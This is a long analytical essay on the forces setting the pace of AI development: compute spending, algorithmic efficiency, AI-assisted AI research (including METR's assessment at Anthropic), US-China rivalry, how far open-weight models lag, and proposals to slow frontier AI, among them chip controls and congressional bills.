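The chipmaker Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and about 93% of it came from data centres, according to the news agency Xinhua. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Nvidia's data-centre customers spend about that much every month. A company may buy chips because its customers are waiting or because it expects a competitor to buy them, and it is not possible to tell which from sales figures alone.

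Spending cannot keep growing at this rate for long. *METR Time Horizons* attributes AI progress largely to companies buying more chips, and estimates that sustaining the growth after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If so, the progress that comes from spending could slow without anyone deciding to slow it.

### Computing power and better methods

Better methods let developers get the same result from less computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as depending on "effective compute", which is

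E = M × C,

where C is the number of operations used in training and M is a multiplier for better methods. Suppose that C grows fourfold in a year and M grows sixfold. Effective compute then grows 24-fold, and on a logarithmic scale methods account for about 56% of the growth. If M only triples, their share falls to 44%. Whether methods matter more than computing power therefore depends on quite uncertain estimates of M.

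To measure progress over many years, researchers need a scale that works for both weak and strong models. Most tests don't provide one, because early models fail them completely and later models get almost everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that the score of model m on test b is

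σ(α(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the test's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. (This C_m is unrelated to the C above.) A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Since many models took several of the same tests, a computer can find the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores.

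Ho and colleagues rated AI models on a single scale of capability and found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also estimated that methods became about six times as efficient each year, though an earlier estimate by some of the same researchers was closer to three. They acknowledge that reducing a model's many abilities to one number is a simplification. Claude models, for example, did better than the scale predicted on a coding test and worse on a test that used images.

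On their scale, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or a little over four months of progress at the average rate. A company that stopped improving its models for half a year could expect several others to pass it.

An experiment on small models found that training efficiency grew much more slowly than sixfold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they improved efficiency by a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year. Sixfold annual gains would have improved it by a factor of more than 46,000 over the same period.

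Part of the gap arises because Patel and Han studied only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

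The other likely reason is that some methods hardly help a small model but help a large one a great deal. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Patel and Han think the main achievement of research on model designs was to make very large training runs possible. The value of such methods and the value of money for large runs therefore depend on each other.

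Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better methods have contributed more than computing power to the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. He adds that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time. He can see data that outsiders cannot, so this is strong evidence about Anthropic. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

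### What this means for limits on computing power

Some laws and proposals use the number of training operations to decide which models need special scrutiny. California's law on frontier AI, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The table shows how many operations it would take to match a model that takes 10^26 to train today, if methods keep improving at a constant rate.

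| Years from now | 1.9 times a year (Patel and Han) | 3 times a year | 6 times a year (Ho and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

At sixfold a year, three years of progress reduce the computation required by a factor of 216. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, the training run would cost about $140 million today and $640,000 in three years, even if chips got no cheaper. The number of organizations that could afford it would grow from perhaps a few dozen to thousands, so restraint would depend on many more people, as with the synthetic horsepox virus.

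A fixed limit on training operations therefore delays gains in capability but does not permanently cap them. Kaplan's figures suggest that a limit of 10^26 operations would already miss many leading models. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls this very bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A reply in the thread points out that Kaplan wrote "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may have exceeded 10^26.

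A limit on a company's total computing power would be harder to escape than a limit on each training run, because it would also reduce the number of experiments. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that limiting only pretraining would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning and to use the waiting time to find better methods.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies now use their own models to write code, design experiments and analyse the results. The best public evidence on how much this helps comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks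 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The estimate is based partly on an index that uses Ho and colleagues' method. METR's central figure was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

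Outsiders cannot check the central conclusion because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, that the tests are becoming too easy for the best models, and that faster progress on well-specified tasks may not mean equally fast progress on messier work.

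There are two good objections to the 80% figure. The first is from the blogger nostalgebraist, who points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that speed-up. Anthropic's speed-up a year later could have come from the same kind of training.

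Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. METR's point about training compute does not rule this out. Tadepalli uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × K^0.45,

where L is research labour, by people or AI, and K is the computing power available for experiments. Suppose that AI doubles L and the company increases K by a factor of 2.5. Progress becomes about 2.2 times as fast, and slightly less than half of the speed-up comes from labour. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. This objection concerns how to divide the credit, because the company bought the extra chips partly to make use of its AI.

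If METR is right, AI must be multiplying individual researchers' productivity by far more than the headline figure. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, reasons that because training compute is growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and computing power matter equally for finding better methods, labour would have to increase by the square of that, a factor of four to nine. She suggests a factor of about ten, because easy improvements run out. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12, though people are poor judges of this. In a randomized trial described in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), early-2025 models made experienced programmers slower. In a follow-up, newer models seemed to speed programmers up, but METR no longer trusted the method, partly because some people refused to do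 certain tasks without AI.

The change is even sharper in OpenAI's data. The company published how well 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, predicted a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

AI assistance is only one possible cause of the break. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that its president described the model released around the time of the break as the combined result of two years of research. If that explains the break, a backlog of mostly human work took effect at once, and the fast rate may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the test sample was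 small and that a measurement error is possible, though he doubts it. Broader capability indexes show no similar break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that the measures differ because some models gain more than others from writing longer answers.

The evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up AI research, but not that AI alone has doubled the pace. METR's assessment deserves more weight than OpenAI's loss data because METR's staff could question researchers and compare several kinds of evidence. But METR's public estimates are compatible with a fairly small effect.

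### How this feedback differs from the other drivers

Demand, curiosity and rivalry lead people to do research, and path dependence affects which line of research they follow. Using AI in AI research makes researchers more productive, whatever their motives, so it strengthens the other drivers. A company that would have taken two years to answer a rival's product might take one.

Feedback also means that how soon the next advance arrives depends on how far the technology has already come. Each improvement speeds up research but also uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones, so progress keeps accelerating only if the gain in speed outweighs the added difficulty. Suppose the first doubling of some measure of capability takes 12 months. If each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, the next four take about 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 and 4.9 months. If each takes 25% longer instead, they take about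 15, 19, 23 and 29 months. In the first case, the formula gives an unlimited number of doublings within five years, which is impossible because chips, electricity and slow experiments would limit progress first.

Nobody knows whether the gains from using AI to build AI will compound, and one year of faster progress cannot show whether they will. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Some forecasters had expected less acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites one who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

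Even with feedback, people still choose whether to pay for the chips, what the AI systems should work on and whether to let them run. But if the feedback compounds, governments and companies have less time to respond to each new capability.

### Money, rivalry and knowledge

Accumulated knowledge mattered most before 2012, when neural networks had few buyers and the important chips came from another industry. It still determines what money can achieve, because no budget in 1995 could have bought a model like GPT-4. Knowledge is also the hardest contribution to reverse, since the published methods would remain even if every AI company closed.

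Spending now determines the size of training runs and the number of experiments. It could change faster than anything else that sets the pace of AI, since investors could lose confidence or governments could restrict chips. If either happened, progress would slow but probably not stop, because researchers could still look for better methods with the chips they had.

The evidence for the effect of rivalry is weaker, mostly founders' writings and episodes such as Google's response to ChatGPT. Rivalry clearly affected when companies released products, and it probably made them spend more before they had the revenue to justify it. It is much harder to say how much later today's models would have arrived with only one leading company. Google had the money and researchers to move faster, but for a while it had little reason to.

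Nobody can divide the pace of AI neatly among these causes. In Tadepalli's model, halving the computing power for experiments slows progress by 27%, and halving research labour slows it by 32%. Halving both slows it by 50%, less than the 59% sum of the separate effects, because each depends on the other. Demand and rivalry are just as hard to separate, since a company that buys chips to serve its customers also gives its competitors a reason to buy more.

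## Whether advanced AI can be slowed or stopped

If one company stops improving its AI, competitors a few months behind will mostly take its place. Slowing the whole field would require the leading developers to agree to slow down, or governments to force them to, and people disagree about whether either could work.

In the Mechanize essay, Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, and argue that barriers "will only delay the inevitable". Besides nuclear weapons, they give three examples of failed attempts to control a technology. Catholic monarchs of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries licensed and censored the printing press but could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition,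 but its restrictions collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

These governments all tried to contain something that already existed, so their failures show little about whether anyone could have prevented its invention. The examples apply to finished AI models, which people can copy as easily as encryption software. Training a new frontier model is different because it takes large data centres full of specialized chips.

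The case for inevitability also depends on how much advanced AI would be worth. At a Senate hearing in 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell put the cash value of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, at $14 quadrillion or more. He called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, notes that Russell did not explain the figure. Russell had signed an open letter that year calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so he presumably thought people could resist this incentive temporarily.

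### Replies to the Mechanize essay

Several critics accept that physics and economics limit what people can build, but deny that these limits leave only one outcome. Some commenters on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, stress how much can depend on one person. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm, and may have prevented a nuclear war. This is good evidence that individuals matter, but Petrov affected whether anyone used nuclear weapons, not whether anyone developed them. Barnett and colleagues could therefore accept the example without giving up their argument.

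Movable type is a more relevant example because it shows that the same invention can have very different effects in different societies. Chinese printers used it centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but it was less practical for a script with thousands of characters than for an alphabet, and it changed Europe far more. Some critics conclude that automation will come anyway, but that who owns the machines and who benefits from them is still undecided. These critics accept the essay's main claim and dispute only its importance.

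The researcher Jan Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, challenges the main claim. He agrees that humanity is not very good at acting together today, but argues that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that it could improve. This is a strong objection, because past failures to control a technology partly reflect the institutions and means of inspection that governments had at the time. Satellites, for example, made it much easier to count missiles. But Kulveit's point does not show that governments will improve quickly enough to affect AI.

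Luke Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can still speed up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones, an approach called differential technological development. If he is right, people can change the order in which technologies arrive, contrary to the Mechanize essay's claim that this order is roughly fixed. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, is more sympathetic to determinism than most critics. But he points out that the Mechanize essay argues at length that technology determines how societies turn out, while devoting only a paragraph and a half, with no evidence, to why a highly automated world would be good.

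Keller's objection matters because Barnett and colleagues want to hasten full automation. They accept that delay may be possible, so people could choose to slow automation down instead. The case for doing so depends on whether a delay would do more good than harm, and we cannot determine that from a theory about what is inevitable.

### When a belief makes itself true

Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think AI will probably transform society from those who are certain it will. To be certain, someone has to be sure that intelligence doesn't require biology, that long-run historical trends will continue, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. Even if each of these claims had a 90% chance of being true given the others, the chance that all three were true would be only 73%. AI has solved famous mathematical problems since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, so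 doubts about what it can do are less convincing now than doubts about whether exponential progress will last.

Fisher and Severini trace the argument from competition to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. In 1993 Vinge argued that superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would do anything to build them first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believe it is.

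Suppose ten companies are developing AGI, and each would pause if it expected at least seven of the other nine to pause. All ten would pause if they all expected the others to, and none would if they all expected the others to continue, so either expectation would prove correct.

Changing people's beliefs can stop a race only if most of the companies would prefer a general pause to continuing. Each company that wants to build AGI whatever the others do makes a pause harder. Three such companies out of ten would make it impossible, because each of the remaining seven would see only six others willing to pause. Mechanize, which welcomes full automation, is clearly an enthusiast rather than a reluctant competitor.

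The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) make a similar argument about countries in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They describe a security dilemma in which one government's spending on AI alarms its rival, and the rival's response then looks like proof that the race was real.

### What senators heard

Leach looked for this kind of belief in six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach divided the transcripts into passages of about three lines, grouped them by theme, and looked for views of AI that industry witnesses often expressed and senators repeated. Leach found three: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead because they will build AI that reflects American values.

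William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, compared AI to a gold rush and said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach argues that this belief made the senators' work easier, because they did not have to design limits on something they considered unstoppable.

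Leach also finds a contradiction in the industry's testimony. Witnesses described AI as inevitable but also as so fragile that strict regulation might stall it. They could have replied that AI will be developed somewhere whatever Congress does, but that regulation could cost the United States its lead. That reply is consistent, but it makes the case against strict regulation depend on a foreign rival.

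The study is good evidence that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways, but weaker evidence that the senators learned this way of talking from the executives. Leach gives typical quotations but does not count how often each view appeared. Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing and Dally used it at the third, so Booker cannot have taken it from Dally's testimony. The categories are also broad. Leach classes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as partly from the tech industry, though Bengio had signed the same letter as Russell.

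Blumenthal correctly predicted that there would be no pause. But he was in a better position than almost anyone to propose one, so his belief that it would not happen may have helped prevent it.

### The race between the United States and China

Washington's main reason for not slowing AI development is competition with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) describes how technology companies promoted the idea of a race. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" when he wanted billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI. One official later concluded that the warning was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that regulation could put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill requiring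 safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

According to Transformer, the Chinese government's priority is getting industries to adopt AI, in order to support the economy and cope with an ageing population. This is the focus of its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, which does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 does say that China will explore ways of developing general AI, but cautiously. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

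The article argues a position and draws on a forthcoming paper by its author and others, one of whom calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". It discloses that Transformer's main funder supported two of the research groups that, in its account, shaped American policy on China. But its evidence about lobbying is specific, and much of it concerns public statements that anyone can check. Companies can exaggerate a threat for profit even when the threat is real, however, so their motives do not show how strong the competition is.

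American and Chinese companies are competing to develop AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, July 2026) reported that Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models. This ranking overstates their popularity, because most Claude users, for example, do not go through OpenRouter. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the model scored 55 on a widely used index, compared with 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

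The AI race differs from the supposed missile gap, in which the Soviet Union had hardly any missiles, because anyone can test a Chinese model. But Americans may have misjudged the Chinese government's goal. Chinese companies can compete closely at the frontier even if their government mainly wants factories and hospitals to use AI. American companies would also keep racing each other if China dropped out.

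Arbel and Tokson add that rivals copy AI advances quickly, so a lead in the race is temporary unless a country uses it to disable its competitor permanently. They admit that self-improving AI could be an exception, but expect diminishing returns to limit how much it improves. If they are wrong about that, even a lead of a few months could be decisive.

### How far behind the followers are

How long a halt by the leading companies would delay AI depends partly on how far behind everyone else is. This gap is best measured for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them with the best closed models available to the public. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177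 days behind.

Other measures of overall ability give similar results. Between January and May 2026, the gap averaged four months, according to the research organization Epoch AI. The gap is larger in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier models.

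These figures depend heavily on the test. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind by Raschka's measure when it appeared in July 2024, but by the measure in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, it had only just caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, from early 2023. Developers can also tune a model to do well on tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. The true gap may therefore be wider than three months, and it is wider still if the leading companies have better unreleased models.

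### How much delay a halt would buy

Suppose that all the leading companies stop today, and consider a capability that they would otherwise have reached in h months. Let g be the gap in months. Followers take g months to catch up with today's best models and then continue at a fraction f of the leaders' old pace, so they need another h/f months. The halt therefore delays the capability by

g + h/f − h.

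The table shows the delay for a capability that the leaders would have reached in a year.

| Followers' pace after catching up, compared with the leaders' old pace | Delay if the gap is 3 months | Delay if the gap is 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 125% | 0.6 months | 4.1 months |
| 100% | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| 80% | 6 months | 9.5 months |
| 50% | 15 months | 18.5 months |

If followers could match the leaders' pace, a halt by the leaders would delay progress only by the time followers needed to catch up. Followers' pace after catching up could matter much more than how far behind they are now. A follower that relies on copying would slow down once there was nothing new to copy. But customers, investors and researchers might move to the companies still developing AI, which could speed up those companies' work.

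A halt also could not recall models that people had already downloaded. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could build working attacks on the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received.

### What followers get from leaders

Followers can learn from a leader even when it keeps its methods secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its models trained to reason at length, and disclosed little about how it worked. Arbel and Tokson point out that other companies still learned from the release that the approach worked on a large scale. Rivals then knew where to put their effort, as they did after Hiroshima. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months after o1.

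Developers behind the leaders can also use the leaders' models directly through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate how much copying and distillation help companies that are behind. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for a several-fold disadvantage in computing power, but probably not a tenfold one. It also expects copying and distillation to help much more with catching up than with overtaking. This suggests that if the leaders stopped, followers would slow down after catching up. The evidence is patchy, though, and a new method could let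 a follower move ahead.

Chinese developers also have abilities of their own. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* argues that distillation alone can hardly explain how close Moonshot's Kimi K3 came to the best American models. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) points out that Moonshot improved on K3 with K3.1 Pro after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. This is some evidence of independent ability, but Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro partly on data it had collected before then.

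### Proposals to slow AI down

Many people who build AI want governments to be able to slow it down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

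The letter is aimed at rivalry, which it describes as putting companies and countries under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Tools for checking what others are doing could reduce that pressure. Signing the letter may also change beliefs. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it helps make the possible need for coordination common knowledge. In the example of the ten companies, a public statement like this could lead reluctant competitors to expect a pause instead of a race.

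Public calls for a slowdown may not be enough to bring one about. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him. But OpenAI and Anthropic also released new flagship models that month, and Google followed in October. Companies that want a general slowdown but will not go first would behave this way, and so would companies that don't really want one.

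In November 2026, Amodei set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The 90-day waiting period is aimed at the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and it is about as long as the lead that Raschka measured. If American companies would otherwise produce a much stronger model every six months, and the wait stretched this to nine months, a follower that did not wait could close a three-month gap within one generation. The American companies would probably lose less of their lead than this, because they could continue other work while they waited.

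David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulators to serve its own interests, for example through rules that keep competitors out. Fisher and Severini quote an earlier version of this objection from the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued in 2023 that some executives warning about AI would profit from rules that protected their companies from start-ups and open-source rivals.

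The worry is reasonable, because a company that spends $10 billion a year can easily afford a $20 million assessment, but one that spends $30 million cannot. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to the largest developers. But cheaper methods will later let smaller companies build equally dangerous models, and the exemption would then cover some of the developers who most need checking.

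Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
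- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Requiring approval before release works mainly through demand, because a developer cannot sell a model it isn't allowed to release. That makes the model less profitable, but the developer could still use it to build the next one unless the regulator also controlled internal use. Liability makes the developer pay for some of the harm that its prices don't reflect. Only the limits on growth would act directly on the pace of development. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If downloadable models stayed three months behind the best public ones, people could by then download models 15 months more advanced than today's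 best public models.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The magazine Reason objected in November that it would criminalize some of today's AI. Casar has since said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sanders again urged a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December.

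The ban would override demand, curiosity and rivalry within the United States. Without similar laws abroad, though, only the leaders would halt, and the delays would be roughly those in the table above. If the ban led China to agree to a matching one, the delay could be much longer.

The only measure already in force slows the followers. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries instead of importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these rented chips entirely.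 If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would improve its models at half the previous pace, as in the bottom row of the delay table.

| Proposal | What it mainly acts on | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Rivalry, and beliefs about what rivals will do | Request to the US government |
| Amodei's plan | AI that speeds up AI research | Proposal for legislation |
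| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Profits from release, liability and, in the SAFE AI Act, the pace of development | Not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | All development of superintelligence in the United States | Introduced, not law |
| Chip rule | Followers' computing power | In force since 19 November |

Chip controls and a domestic slowdown could work together, because controls that lengthen the American lead would let American companies wait without falling behind. But a government that uses the extra lead to go faster gains no time for safety. The controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, and may convince its leaders that they are in a race after all. In April, Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese developers was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, but was much less certain about later years. In early December, Congress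 was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill.
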